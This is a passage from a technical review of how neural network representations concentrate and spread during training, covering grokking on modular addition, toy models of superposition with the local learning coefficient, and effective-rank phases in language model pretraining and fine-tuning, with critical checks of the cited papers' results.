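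This is a problem for theories that explain the delay by weight shrinkage alone. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, derive a delay proportional to log(V₁/V₂)/(ηλ), where V₁ and V₂ are the sums of squared weights at memorization and after grokking, η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay. *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (2026) cites a similar earlier result, in which the delay grows with the logarithm of the initial weight scale divided by λ. Truong and colleagues' law fits their own transformers well, with a correlation of 0.91 between calculated and measured delays over seven moduli. But its derivation assumes the loss gradient is zero as soon as the network fits its training data, whereas He and colleagues find that the gradient still acts on the weights when their network begins to generalize.

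Weight decay produces grokking only within a limited range. Truong and colleagues trained ten transformers at each of eight weight decay values, using half of the sums modulo 97. Within 15,000 steps, none generalized at 0.01 or below, all did between 0.1 and 1, three did at 2, and none did at 5. These limits depend on the setup. In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, Manir and Rupa (2026) used the same modulus with a wider transformer and 20 percent of the sums, and their networks generalized fastest at 5. They also trained multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which have layers of neurons but no attention, using plain gradient descent with momentum instead of Adam. The best value for the MLPs was 0.001, and at 0.002 they could not memorize the training sums.

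Networks can generalize without the strong concentration that weight decay produces. Nanda and colleagues replaced weight decay with dropout, which switches off randomly chosen neurons at each training step. Of three networks trained with half the neurons off, two reached a test loss below 10⁻⁸, lower than the main network's. Yet the Gini coefficients of their embeddings were about 0.25, versus 0.55 to 0.80 in the networks with weight decay. The researchers suspect that dropout forces the network to keep redundant copies, or that these networks needed more training.

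### Whether the frequencies form together

575-lab's second transformer closely follows the original setup, training on 30 percent of the sums modulo 113 with a weight decay of 1. 575-lab used its checkpoints, one for every 100 epochs, to determine when each frequency appeared. Each frequency has a plane in the embedding space where the numbers should lie on a circle. Purity is the fraction of the signal in that plane that oscillates at the right frequency, with a baseline of about 50 percent. The shares in the table are fractions of the embedding's total variance.

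| Frequency | Purity first above 90% | Share at epoch 1,000 | Share at epoch 10,017, when test accuracy passes 90% | Final share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | epoch 4,100 | 4.7% | 14.4% | 20.2% |
| 21 | epoch 8,400 | 2.8% | 16.8% | 27.2% |
| 44 | epoch 9,600 | 2.2% | 14.3% | 27.1% |
| 26 | epoch 10,300 | 2.4% | 8.5% | 17.3% |

The circles form one after another, over more than 6,000 epochs. The representation therefore spreads from one frequency to four if we count clean circles, but concentrates if we measure how variance is distributed across all 56 frequencies. The four frequencies hold 12 percent of the variance at epoch 1,000, 54 percent at the transition and 92 percent at the end. Given these shares, the participation ratio over all frequencies is at most 53, 12 and 4.6 at those three points.

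Frequency 34 did not dominate at any of the three dates. Among the four frequencies alone, the participation ratio was 3.6 at epoch 1,000, 3.8 at the transition and 3.9 at the end, close to the maximum of 4 throughout. The clean circle at frequency 34 also did not give the network a usable solution, since good test accuracy came almost 6,000 epochs later. It would therefore be misleading to say that structure in this run formed early on one frequency and then spread to others.

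Some frequencies also grew and then vanished. Frequency 6 reached 2.8 percent by epoch 9,000 and fell to 0.1 percent by epoch 15,000. Frequency 25 briefly reached 7 percent before it also vanished. After epoch 15,000, the representation did not change for the remaining 25,000 epochs.

An earlier run with the same settings, seed and data ended with five frequencies instead of four. The fifth was frequency 6, which later disappeared in the second run. 575-lab attributes the difference to rounding errors, which depend on the order in which the graphics processor adds numbers and can grow over 40,000 training steps. The final number of frequencies therefore depends partly on chance, so small differences in this number between single runs mean little.

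### Concentration after grokking

Manir and Rupa compared the embeddings of three networks after training on arithmetic modulo 97. The five strongest frequencies held 98.5 percent of the energy in a transformer, 74.7 percent in an MLP with GELU activation (a smooth relative of ReLU) and 75.6 percent in an MLP with ReLU. All three embeddings were concentrated, since five frequencies would hold only about 10 percent if the energy were spread evenly. The ReLU network took about three times as long to generalize as the GELU network but ended with nearly the same concentration.

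Manir and Rupa suggest that attention promotes sparsity over frequencies. Their comparison can't establish this, because it has one run per network and the transformer also had a different optimizer and weight decay. The transformer's top five frequencies include frequency 0, a constant that carries no information about the number, so its energy in actual waves is lower than the top-five figure suggests. Results from Nanda and colleagues also suggest that attention isn't the cause. Their two-layer transformers have more attention than the one-layer transformers, but their embeddings were less sparse, with Gini coefficients of 0.55 to 0.68, compared with 0.75 to 0.80 for most of the one-layer networks modulo 113.

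Truong and colleagues measured how much of the energy in a network's output lay outside the main Fourier components of the final solution. They identified these components by averaging the spectra of five trained transformers and taking the 21 that held 99 percent of the energy. The share outside this set averaged 11.9 percent before grokking and 0.25 percent after. A random list of answers would have had at least 78 percent outside, so most of the energy was in the right components well before the network generalized. This agrees with the noisy Fourier solution that He and colleagues describe. However, Truong and colleagues measured only every 500 steps, and their networks grokked between steps 1,600 and 2,000, so the average from before grokking may include much of circuit formation.

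They also report that the energy outside the set did not return during 5,000 further steps. But their values right after grokking and at the end are identical to three significant figures in all five runs, which would be surprising if they were measured separately while the networks were still training. 575-lab's checkpoints are better evidence that the concentrated state is stable, although they cover only one run at this modulus.

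### Why other networks keep every frequency

Individual neurons concentrate on particular frequencies both in the transformer and in the two-layer networks that ended with every frequency in use. The results seem to conflict because nearly all of the transformer's neurons settle on the same few frequencies, and this difference needs explaining.

The amount of training data does not explain why these networks differ in their number of frequencies. The network of Li and colleagues trained on only half of the possible inputs but kept every frequency, while a transformer that Nanda and colleagues trained on 90 percent of the inputs had four key frequencies. Their transformers trained on 40 to 80 percent had between two and five, though the count of two may be too low, because those two frequencies explained only 64 percent of the variance in that network's scores. The transformers trained on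 60 percent or more generalized at once, so a network can end up with few frequencies even without a long delay between memorization and generalization.

Width can't explain the difference either, because the transformer and the two-layer network of He and colleagues both have 512 neurons. If each of 512 neurons were independently assigned one of 56 frequencies at random, the chance of even one frequency going unused would be under 1 percent, yet the transformer leaves about 50 unused. The gap remains with a smaller modulus, since the transformers trained modulo 53 used three or four of 26 frequencies.

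Weight decay could reduce the number of independent frequency choices by eliminating neurons. In the networks that Wang and colleagues trained on partly mislabeled sums, weight decay suppresses some neurons while others develop a dominant frequency. But even 20 surviving neurons choosing independently would cover about 17 of the 56 frequencies. The transformer's 433 single-frequency neurons use only five, so their choices must depend on one another.

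The shared embedding is the most plausible explanation for why transformers concentrate on a few frequencies. In the two-layer network with one-hot inputs, every neuron has its own weight for each number and can develop its own wave. In a transformer, all neurons read the same embedding. More neurons can easily use a frequency that is already strong there, and training strengthens that frequency further as they do. Weight decay also penalizes each additional frequency in the embedding. The MLPs of Manir and Rupa fit this explanation, since they have a shared embedding but no attention and also concentrate on a few frequencies. The explanation remains untested, however, because none of these experiments varied the embedding alone.

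A network can also use few frequencies with little loss of accuracy. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proves that a number of frequencies proportional to the logarithm of the modulus is enough for a good margin. In its experiments, the number of frequencies in both transformers and MLPs grew roughly with that logarithm. Single-frequency solutions were rare and appeared only at extreme training settings.

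The learning rule also affects how many frequencies a network relies on. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) compares a standard network with one trained under a modified rule, on addition modulo 31. It ranks the input frequencies by their power in the first layer, then keeps or removes the strongest and measures test accuracy. Both networks relied on a small set of frequencies, but the one trained under the modified rule spread its dependence over more of them.

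## Features added in stages in toy models of superposition

Most of the networks trained on modular addition narrow down to a few frequencies, at least within each neuron. A small network that must store more features than it has dimensions can instead add features one at a time during training. It is also simple enough that one can calculate the downside of adding each feature.

### The model

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, introduced the model. Its input x is a list of n numbers, one per feature. Each number is usually zero and otherwise falls at random between 0 and 1. A matrix W compresses the list to a shorter vector h = Wx with m entries, and the network then tries to rebuild the input as

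x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

The loss is the squared error, with more weight on the more important features. Column Wᵢ of W is the direction that stores feature i, and a column of length zero means the network does not store the feature. If only feature i is active, at strength μ, the output for feature j is ReLU(μ · Wᵢ·Wⱼ + bⱼ).

Without the ReLU, storing more than m features has no benefit. With it, the number of features stored depends on how rarely they are active. Elhage and colleagues trained networks to store five features of differing importance in two dimensions. When the features were always active, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and ignored the rest. When each feature was zero 80 percent of the time, it stored four, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 percent, it stored all five, as a pentagon. These were separate networks trained on different data,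 so the results don't show how one network changes during training.

### What a polygon costs

Suppose n features are represented by directions of length 1, evenly spaced in a plane. The overlap between neighbors is cos(2π/n), which is 0 for four features, 0.31 for five and 0.5 for six. In all three cases, the other overlaps are zero or negative, and the ReLU turns negative readings into zero. A square therefore stores four features perfectly as long as only one is active at a time. In a pentagon, a feature at full strength causes a false reading of 0.31 on each neighbor.

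A negative bias can remove most of this false reading, but it also shrinks the true values, as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes in a review of the theory. The network can partly compensate by making its columns longer.

*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) works out the best compromise for six equally important features in two dimensions, in the limit where exactly one feature is active at a time. The best pentagon has columns of length 1.17 and biases of −0.28. When the active feature has strength μ, its output is 1.37μ − 0.28 and each neighbor's output is 0.42μ − 0.28, with negative values set to zero. The neighbors' outputs should be zero. They stay at zero until μ passes 0.67 and reach only 0.14 at full strength. The active feature's output is zero for μ below 0.21 and about 0.09 too high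 at full strength.

Their loss formula, scaled so that an ignored feature adds 1, gives each stored feature a loss of 0 in the square, 0.05 in the pentagon and 0.14 in the hexagon. Nearly three quarters of the loss per feature in the pentagon and hexagon comes from distortion of the feature's own value, and the rest comes from false readings. The total loss for all six features is 2 for a square with two features ignored, 1.24 for a pentagon with one ignored, and 0.87 for the hexagon. Each added feature lowers the total loss, even though it makes every stored feature a little less accurate.

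### Plateaus and jumps during training

Chen and colleagues trained this six-feature network on 1,000 samples for 4,500 epochs, starting from a square plus a little random noise. In their main example, the loss stayed flat, dropped suddenly, stayed flat again and dropped once more. Each plateau matched a polygon at which the gradient of the loss is zero.

The first plateau was a square with three working features and one dead corner, meaning a direction whose bias is so negative that its output is always zero. The first jump completed the square, and the second turned it into a pentagon. The table gives the loss and the complexity (the local learning coefficient, or LLC, explained below) at each of these points and at two others that the example did not reach.

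| Configuration | Features stored | Loss | LLC, exact | LLC, estimated (± standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square with a dead corner | 3 | 0.153 | – | 4.1 ± 0.7 |
| Square | 4 | 0.104 | – | 5.8 ± 1.5 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 0.069 | 7 | 7.7 ± 0.9 |
| Pentagon, constant guess for the sixth feature | 5 | 0.062 | 8.5 | 9.9 ± 1.3 |
| Hexagon | 6 | 0.048 | 8.5 | 9.0 ± 0.6 |

The constant guess is a small positive bias on an ignored feature, which makes the network always output the feature's average value, 1/12. The square in the table also has this bias for one of its two ignored features, and the square with a dead corner has it for two.

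The jump from square to pentagon is a fuller redistribution than the stepwise learning of frequencies, where new groups of neurons joined while the old ones kept their function, because here the four stored features have to move. The angle between neighbors shrinks from 90 to 72 degrees, all four columns lengthen, and their biases fall from 0 to −0.28. Elhage and colleagues define a feature's dimensionality as its squared length divided by the sum of all the features' squared projections onto its direction. Each stored feature's dimensionality falls from one half in the square to two fifths in the pentagon. On the scale used above, the combined loss of the four old features rises from 0 to 0.19, while the loss of the new one falls from 0.88 to 0.05.

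Effective rank does not reflect this change. The two singular values of W are equal for any regular polygon, so the effective rank is 2 for the square, the pentagon and the hexagon. *Emergent phases of superposition* (Guo, Liu and Gore, 2026) instead uses the participation ratio of the squared column lengths, which is 4, 5 and 6 respectively.

Most runs had no jump. Apart from the main example, Chen and colleagues show jumps in seven runs out of 30 random seeds. Three of the seven went from a square to a pentagon, and the other four only filled in missing corners of a square.

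The sequences listed in the paper also follow a pattern that it does not discuss. Each jump that adds a feature stores one that was previously ignored and had a positive bias, and the additions stop when no such features are left. Runs whose first listed plateau had one, two, three or four dead features, meaning features with negative biases and zero output, ended with five, four, three and two features stored, respectively. This is probably because a feature whose output is zero for every input gives its bias no gradient, so training cannot directly revive it. Dead features can still revive, as in one listed step where the sixth feature of a pentagon changes from a zero output to the constant guess. But the number of features that a run eventually stored seems to have depended mostly on how many were dead early on.

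No observed run moved from a pentagon to the hexagon, although the hexagon has the lowest loss. Chen and colleagues show that at the pentagon with a constant guess, the loss curves upward in every direction except rotation, which leaves the loss unchanged. A network there is at a local minimum and would need a chance push from gradient noise to escape. In this model, adding features one at a time can stop short of the best solution.

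Elhage and colleagues had already seen related behavior in larger toy models. In one network whose features all ended up in opposite pairs, the dimensionality of individual features jumped between values during training, and some features swapped places as the loss dropped. Another network represented six features in three dimensions. The features formed two groups of three, and those within each group were always active together. The network first learned a linear solution like that of principal component analysis, then later moved the features to the corners of an octahedron. Elhage and colleagues left open whether superposition generally appears early or late in training.

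They also warn that gradient descent has a much harder time in a two-dimensional hidden space than in a three-dimensional one, and that networks often get stuck in poor solutions there. The clean plateaus may be partly due to using only two dimensions, which leaves directions little room to move past each other.

### The local learning coefficient

The LLC measures how precisely the parameters must be set to keep the loss low. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define it through a volume. Around a minimum of the loss, take all the nearby parameters whose loss is within ε of the minimum, and let V(ε) be the volume they fill. As ε shrinks, the volume usually shrinks as

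V(ε) ∝ ε^λ,

and the exponent λ is the LLC. (In some cases a logarithmic factor multiplies the right-hand side.) Halving a small tolerance takes about λ more bits to specify the parameters.

For the loss w₁² + w₂², the region with loss below ε is a disc whose area is proportional to ε, so the LLC, λ, is 1. For w₁²w₂⁴, the region extends far along both axes and λ is only 1/4. A model in which every parameter matters separately has an LLC of half the number of parameters. Neural networks usually have a lower LLC because many changes to their parameters don't change the output.

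For the pentagon and the hexagon, the LLC is half the number of constrained directions in parameter space. The six-feature network has 18 parameters: 12 entries in W and six biases. At the hexagon, only rotating the figure leaves the output unchanged, so 17 directions are constrained and the LLC is 8.5. At the pentagon, the column and bias of the ignored feature can also vary, at least slightly, without changing the output. This frees three more directions, leaving 14 constrained and an LLC of 7. Each feature the network represents therefore adds 1.5 to the LLC.

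The pentagon with a constant guess stores one feature fewer than the hexagon, but both have an LLC of 8.5, so the LLC is not a count of features. The pentagon's guess has to be exactly 1/12 and its sixth column exactly zero, so rotation is the only change that leaves the loss the same.

Outside such special cases, researchers have to estimate the LLC. Lau and colleagues perturb the parameters with a noisy version of gradient descent, staying near the point of interest, and measure the average rise in loss. They multiply this rise by n/log n, where n is the number of samples, to get the estimate. The method works on much larger models, including linear networks with 100 million parameters, and later work applies it to single attention heads. It can also distinguish networks with nearly the same training loss. In an image classifier, higher learning rates and smaller batches led to lower estimates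 even where the training loss had fallen to nearly zero.

The estimates in the toy model are rough. The value for the square has a standard deviation of 1.5, as large as the effect of a whole feature. With fixed settings, the method returned negative values for the simplest configurations because the perturbed network moved to a different one with lower loss. Chen and colleagues corrected this for the values in the table by using smaller steps and discarding runs that left the original configuration. They could not do this while following a training run because they did not know in advance which plateau the network would reach. The ordering of the plateaus was still as expected.

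### Trading loss against complexity

Singular learning theory, the branch of statistics behind the LLC, explains why a simpler polygon can be preferable to a more accurate one. It concerns Bayesian learning, which assigns a probability to every setting of the parameters given the data. The total probability of the settings around a given polygon is approximately e^(−F), where

F ≈ nL + λ log n + c.

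Here n is the number of samples, L is the loss, and c is a constant that reflects the starting assumptions. The first term (loss) grows faster with n than the second (complexity), so complexity dominates only when data is scarce.

Going from the pentagon to the hexagon lowers L by 0.0206, raises λ by 1.5 and raises c by 2.75. The two polygons are equally probable when 0.0206n = 1.5 log n + 2.75, which gives n ≈ 601. When Chen and colleagues drew random samples from the actual distribution, the hexagon became more probable than the pentagon between n = 600 and n = 700. This is one of the few successful quantitative predictions in this area.

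But the Bayesian prediction is about the amount of data, and training adds steps while the data stays the same. Chen and colleagues propose that every jump during training has a matching Bayesian transition behind it. In their runs the estimated local learning coefficient rose at every jump, and their calculations support a match for all but two of the jumps, where the result was unclear. However, not every Bayesian transition has a matching jump in training. The best confirmed one, from pentagon to hexagon, never appeared in their training runs.

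The starting points also make the rise in complexity less surprising. One set of runs began near a square, and another 400 runs began at configurations drawn from the Bayesian distribution for only 100 samples, which favors simple solutions. A run that starts simple has few ways to reach a lower loss other than becoming more complex. Starting from a pentagon or hexagon with badly placed directions would be a stronger test of the idea.

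### All features at once

In a different model, superposition removes the order in which features are learned. In *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a "student" network to copy a fixed "teacher" that multiplies each of 1,024 features by its importance. Feature i has frequency proportional to i^(−a) and importance i^(−b).

They first gave the student as many dimensions as features, so that each feature has its own entry in the student's matrix. Entry i approaches its target as 1 − exp(−ηλᵢt), where η is the learning rate, t is training time and λᵢ (here a variance, not an LLC) is proportional to the feature's frequency. With a = 1.1, feature 100 takes about 160 times as long as feature 1. Frequency alone sets these speeds, and importance only determines how much each feature contributes to the loss. No feature waits for another to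 finish, so this version of "few first, more later" has no plateaus. The loss falls smoothly, in the middle of training, as t^(−α) with

α = (a + 2b − 1)/a.

For a = 1.1 and equal importance (b = 0), α is 0.09, and halving the loss requires training for about 2,000 times as long. The remaining loss comes mostly from the many rare features that the student has hardly begun to learn.

They then compressed the features into 512, 256 or 128 dimensions by giving each a fixed random direction, and added a ReLU and a bias to the output. The exponent rose to about 1 for every combination of a and b they tried, so doubling the training time was enough to halve the loss. At t = 1,000, with time counted as steps multiplied by the learning rate, the student without superposition had learned about 400 features. With superposition, the losses of all 1,024 features were falling together. Zixin Chen and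 colleagues attribute this to each hidden dimension receiving a mix of frequent and rare features, so that no part of the student's matrix depends on rare features alone for its updates. The advantage is temporary, because the loss of a student with too few dimensions levels off above zero.

A weakness of the comparison is that the full-width student, which had no superposition, also had no ReLU or bias. According to the paper's own analysis, the exponent of 1 appears only with both, so a fair test would add them to that student too. The exponent also doesn't by itself show that features are learned in parallel, because the paper's theory without superposition also gives about 1 if feature frequencies fall exponentially instead of as a power law.

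The evidence that all features are learned together also needs careful interpretation. Part of it is a plot of the student's matrix, which is full under superposition and diagonal without it. Each row and column of the full matrix is a hidden dimension that mixes many features, so counting filled entries doesn't count learned features. The per-feature losses are better evidence, but the loss on a rare feature's output includes false readings while the feature is absent, and random directions spread these over all outputs. Some of the shared decline in loss may therefore come from falling interference.

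### Whether few features come first

Results from the two models seem to conflict on whether superposition makes learning sequential because they measure different things. In the polygon model, the network has to learn its directions, and a feature it ignores has a column of length zero. In the student model, every feature has a direction of length 1 before training begins, so the participation ratio of the squared column lengths stays at 1,024 throughout training. Features therefore can't enter the student's representation one by one, and the student instead learns to use directions it already has.

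Zixin Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with directions that could change during training, and the exponents stayed near 1, at 1.08, 0.99 and 0.99 for the three sizes. They report the loss for these runs but not when each feature was learned. The directions again started out random, so they presumably covered every feature from the beginning. Starting the same network with columns near zero would show whether features then enter in order of frequency.

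The starting point matters in other models too. The theory of how networks learn modular addition frequencies in steps assumes very small starting weights. According to *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025), researchers have proved stepwise learning for some linear networks and for two-layer networks on particular data, but have not proved it for the full training of deeper networks.

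The learning rule also affects the order in which features are learned. In *From Parallel to Sequential*, Jacobs and Burkholz (2026) compare ordinary gradient descent with Muon, a newer optimizer that rescales each update so that all its directions have similar strength. In the idealized case without noise, gradient descent learns one feature at a time, while Muon learns them in parallel. Computing Muon's updates from small batches of data adds noise, which makes learning sequential again. Their derivation covers deep linear models, which have no superposition in the sense used here, but it shows that the order of learning can change while the data and the network stay the same.

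A network can also finish training with only some of the features stored. Guo and colleagues trained the toy model on 10,000 equally frequent features, about 50 of them active at a time, and varied the width. In narrow networks, some features ended with nearly equal lengths and the rest with lengths near zero, although nothing in the data distinguished the two groups. The number stored rose continuously with width until every feature was stored. The width at which this happens grows roughly in proportion to the number of active features. Because these results come from finished networks, they don't show the order in which features are learned. They suggest that at this size the number of stored features can change smoothly, without visible jumps like the one between a square and a pentagon.

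*The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (2026) argues that superposition builds up gradually in networks that learn two or three tasks at once. According to the paper, the weights move along a single direction during memorization and then along more, and the network generalizes once their path spans enough directions. This is weak evidence that the number of features grows, because any path that bends through weight space spans more directions as it gets longer, whether or not the network stores more features.

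In the toy models, features can enter one at a time when a network starts with few of them represented and the optimizer favors the strongest remaining one. Adding a feature can force the earlier ones to rearrange. A few features do not come first when the network starts with a random direction for every feature. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how far their results extend to real networks. The researchers could count features in this model because they generated the data from a known set, and nobody has such a list for a language model.

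## Transformer activations that concentrate and then spread

Researchers who look for early concentration and later spread in transformers usually measure activations, because they don't have a list of the language model's features. Jin and colleagues report this pattern most directly, in a knowledge-graph experiment.

### The knowledge-graph experiment

Jin and colleagues generated artificial facts to control which ones the model could memorize and which it had to deduce. Each fact links one entity to another through a relation. Logical rules create further facts. For example, if relation 1 links x to y and relation 2 links y to z, a rule might add that relation 3 links x to z. The model reads each fact character by character and has to complete the last entity.

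The main model has 1.34 billion parameters, 32 layers and a hidden state with 2,048 coordinates. Jin and colleagues evaluated it every 200 steps on a fixed set of training facts. The share of energy in the largest 5 percent of coordinates rose from 0.275 to 0.318 near step 1,300, then fell to 0.278 by step 5,000. Most of the gain in accuracy came during the rise. The share in the largest 10 percent peaked at 0.483 and fell to 0.442. A model with 170 million parameters showed a similar rise and fall.

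They call the rise "feature selection" and the fall "feature consolidation". In their interpretation, the network first amplifies a few useful features and later distributes the information over a broader, more reliable set. They expect activations to spread further for familiar inputs than for unfamiliar ones, because the network has trained more on the familiar inputs.

Their own results can be used to check this last claim. They tested the model on facts from the training data, unseen facts that follow from rules with at least three steps, and unseen facts that follow from rules with one or two. The short rules are harder because they often allow several valid answers to the same question. The table gives accuracy and top-5-percent energy for each set.

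| Step | Training facts | Unseen, long rules | Unseen, short rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 78%, 0.3028 | 57%, 0.3054 | 37%, 0.3084 |
| 2,000 | 83%, 0.3000 | 63%, 0.3023 | 34%, 0.3055 |
| 2,500 | 81%, 0.2960 | 63%, 0.2975 | 38%, 0.3011 |

Harder questions produce slightly more concentrated hidden states. But over these 1,000 steps the energy spread out about equally on all three sets, and the gap between the training facts and the hardest set fell from 0.0056 to 0.0051. If spreading were specific to familiar inputs, the gap should have grown. It may have grown after step 2,500, while the spreading continued.

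### A theory of contraction and expansion

To explain the curve, Jin and colleagues use a simplified model of how the hidden state hᵢ of each training input i moves:

dhᵢ/dt = −(1/n) Σₖ Kᵢₖ gₖ − λhᵢ + rᵢ.

Here n is the number of inputs, and gₖ is the gradient of the loss on input k with respect to its hidden state. Kᵢₖ measures how strongly an update on input k moves the hidden state of input i, λ is the weight decay, and rᵢ covers all other influences. The equation is exact if the layers below are frozen and a single linear map produces the hidden state, but it is an assumption for a full transformer.

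Early in training, the output weights that turn hidden states into scores are close to zero. The gradient gₖ passes through these weights, so it is small too, and the decay term dominates. The hidden states shrink until the gradients are large enough to balance the decay.

The later expansion requires several more assumptions, which have to hold together for some period:

- A fixed fraction of the training inputs stays hard, so the network keeps giving their correct answers too little probability.
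- For each hard input, one wrong answer scores clearly higher than all other wrong answers.
- The signs of the hidden state's coordinates already match the direction that separates the right answer from this wrong one.
- Updates on one hard input barely affect the others, and the network already handles the remaining inputs well.

Under these conditions, the gradients enlarge the coordinates faster than weight decay shrinks them. This does not happen for inputs that resemble nothing in the training data, so the theory links spread to training support. Jin and colleagues prove the contraction and the expansion separately, and they note that the proofs do not guarantee that both occur in one run.

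The theory doesn't fit the experiment well. It describes the average absolute value of the coordinates, which depends on the vector's length, but the experiment measures top-k energy, which doesn't. If weight decay shrinks the vector (3, 1) to (1.5, 0.5), the average falls from 2 to 1, but the larger coordinate still holds 90 percent of the energy. Uniform shrinkage therefore cannot produce the measured rise in concentration. The training details also specify no weight decay, so the term that drives the contraction was missing from the run. Finally, the proof attributes the expansion to inputs that the network still gets wrong, while the interpretation attributes the spread to inputs it has mastered.

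The learning rate is another possible cause. It increased over the first 20 percent of training (1,000 of 5,000 steps) and then declined. Concentration peaked a few hundred steps after the learning rate did. Repeating the run with a longer or shorter warmup would show whether the peak in concentration shifts with the peak in learning rate.

### Richer features or a return to noise

The network may still have its features even though the final values are close to those of Gaussian noise. A single feature stored along a random direction in 2,048 dimensions has a top-5-percent energy of about 0.28, and so does a sum of a hundred such features. The return to the starting value therefore shows that the hidden state's energy is no longer concentrated in particular coordinates, but not how many features the state contains. The energy is spread more evenly in the final vector than at the peak, but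 still far from uniformly, since coordinates of equal size would give 0.05.

Trained language models do not necessarily end at the noise level. Jin and colleagues report a top-5-percent energy of 0.57 for Qwen2.5-1.5B, a public model, when a related sentence precedes the question, and 0.76 when a random word does. These values need some caution because the same table lists a normalized effective rank of 0.67 for the related sentence. Under the paper's formulas, that rank is impossible at that concentration, so one of the columns must come from a different calculation.

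An ablation could test whether the network relies on the large coordinates. At each checkpoint, researchers would set the largest 5 percent of coordinates to zero, separately delete randomly chosen coordinates with the same total energy, and compare the damage. If the network depends on a few coordinates early in training, deleting the large ones should do more damage than the random deletion at step 1,300, and the difference should shrink by step 5,000.

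That test still depends on the choice of axes. To check whether the later network uses more features, one could find the directions along which the hidden states vary most across many questions and keep only the first k. If the k needed to preserve the answers grows after step 1,300, the network has come to use more directions. The comparison should include only questions that the network answers correctly at both checkpoints, because otherwise newly learned facts would look like a wider representation of old ones.

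*The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* studies a small transformer that learns to predict line breaks in fixed-width text. The network develops a curve in activation space that tracks the number of characters in the line. Repeatedly deleting the subspace that contains this count during training has no effect early on, then does increasing damage as the curve forms.

### Collapse, expansion and compression in pretraining

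*Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, by Melody Li, Agrawal and colleagues, studies the language models OLMo-2, with 1 and 7 billion parameters, and Pythia, with 160 million to 12 billion. The developers of both families released checkpoints from training. For each checkpoint, the researchers ran 15,000 text sequences through the model, collected the final hidden state of the last token, and measured how these vectors vary across sequences.

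They used two measures, RankMe and αReQ. RankMe is the effective rank, computed from each principal direction's share of the variance. αReQ measures how quickly the variance falls from one principal direction to the next by fitting the i-th variance to i^(−α). With α = 1, the tenth direction has a tenth of the variance of the first, and with α = 2 it has a hundredth. A high α therefore means a concentrated representation, usually with a low effective rank.

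The loss fell almost steadily, but the effective rank changed direction twice. The effective rank collapsed quickly during warmup, while the learning rate increased. It then grew two- to threefold in what the researchers call the entropy-seeking phase, and fell again in the compression-seeking phase, as variance concentrated along the leading directions. They found the same sequence in intermediate layers. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model later went through further expansion and compression.

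The phases coincide with different kinds of learning. The researchers compared Pythia's predictions with those of a simple model that looks up the longest run of preceding words that also appears in the training data. On TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, 72 percent of these matches were four tokens or shorter. Pythia's agreement with the lookup model peaked late in the expansion, then leveled off or fell slightly. Accuracy on TriviaQA rose suddenly at about the time of the peak, and most of the gain came during compression. Accuracy on SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions, improved during both phases.

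The initial collapse and recovery resemble the rise and fall of top-k energy, but top-k energy describes the coordinates of single vectors, while RankMe describes differences between vectors. Jin and colleagues' model also made most of its accuracy gains while its energy concentrated, whereas the larger OLMo-2 model, at step 1,000, still continued a sentence about a ship on the horizon by repeating one phrase. The early collapse in language models is therefore weak evidence that a useful representation forms along a few directions.

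Melody Li and colleagues reproduced the three phases in a small linear model with a softmax output, which turns scores into probabilities. The phases appeared only when some classes were more common than others and the hidden state had fewer dimensions than there were classes. When either condition was missing, the representation expanded and leveled off. With both in place, the common classes separate first, and the representation then expands as predictions for them become more confident. When the rare classes start to separate, the model has no unused dimensions left, so it reuses existing directions. The strongest directions grow fastest because growth is proportional to size.

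In this small model, effective rank falls just as the network begins to distinguish more classes, so a falling effective rank in a language model does not imply that the model represents fewer features.

An ablation on finished models gives another reason for caution. Keeping only the ten directions with the most variance reduced Pythia-1B's accuracy on SciQ from 83.8 to 22.5 percent, which is close to chance for four answers. Keeping the top 50 gave 31.8 percent. Deleting the top ten, however, left accuracy at 84.9 percent, and deleting the top 50 left it at 83.5. The researchers conclude that measures should use the whole spectrum. But RankMe weights each direction by its variance, so directions that matter little for these questions could account for much of the change in RankMe. Repeating the ablation at successive checkpoints would be more informative than another effective-rank curve.

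Melody Li and colleagues describe their findings as primarily correlational. Across the larger Pythia models, the correlation between SciQ accuracy and effective rank over training ranged from −0.64 to −0.89. Accuracy also improved while effective rank was rising, so the negative sign depends partly on how many checkpoints fall in each phase.

Other training runs show related sequences. *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026) measured a different kind of dimension in the later layers of Pythia-1.4B and also found a sharp drop, a recovery and a late fall. *Logic Before Language* (2026) also found the general pattern of expansion and compression, but its timing and strength varied between layers. In that study, the model trained first on formal logical derivations had a much lower effective rank in the middle and later stages of language training.

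Starting from pretrained weights can prevent the initial collapse across all layers. *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold* (2026) trained 28-layer models on time series, starting from either random weights or a language model's weights. With random weights, effective rank collapsed in all layers at once and then expanded. With the language model's weights, the early and late layers lost rank while roughly layers 8 to 17 gained it. This redistribution is largely hidden in the average over layers, which fell only moderately.

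### Changes after pretraining

The training that usually follows pretraining also changes a language model's effective rank. Melody Li and colleagues followed the Tülu models, which start from Llama-3.1-8B, through three stages. Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, raised effective rank. Direct preference optimization, which trains it to favor the preferred answer in each pair, raised it further. Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, which rewards answers that a program verifies as correct, lowered it.

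They link the final decline to a loss of variety. After 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning, the model solved more competition mathematics problems than the model it started from when each had 16 attempts per problem, but fewer when each had 256. This would happen if reinforcement learning concentrated the model on solutions it already favored and made rarer ones less likely. However, the three stages always came in the same order, so the comparison does not separate each method's effect from that of the stages before it.

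Their evidence about the drawbacks of expansion is less direct. They took checkpoints from different points in OLMo-2-1B's pretraining and fine-tuned them on a dialogue dataset. After fine-tuning, later checkpoints had a lower loss on that dataset but a higher loss on a different one. The later checkpoints had a higher effective rank, but they had also seen more data, and either could have caused the difference.

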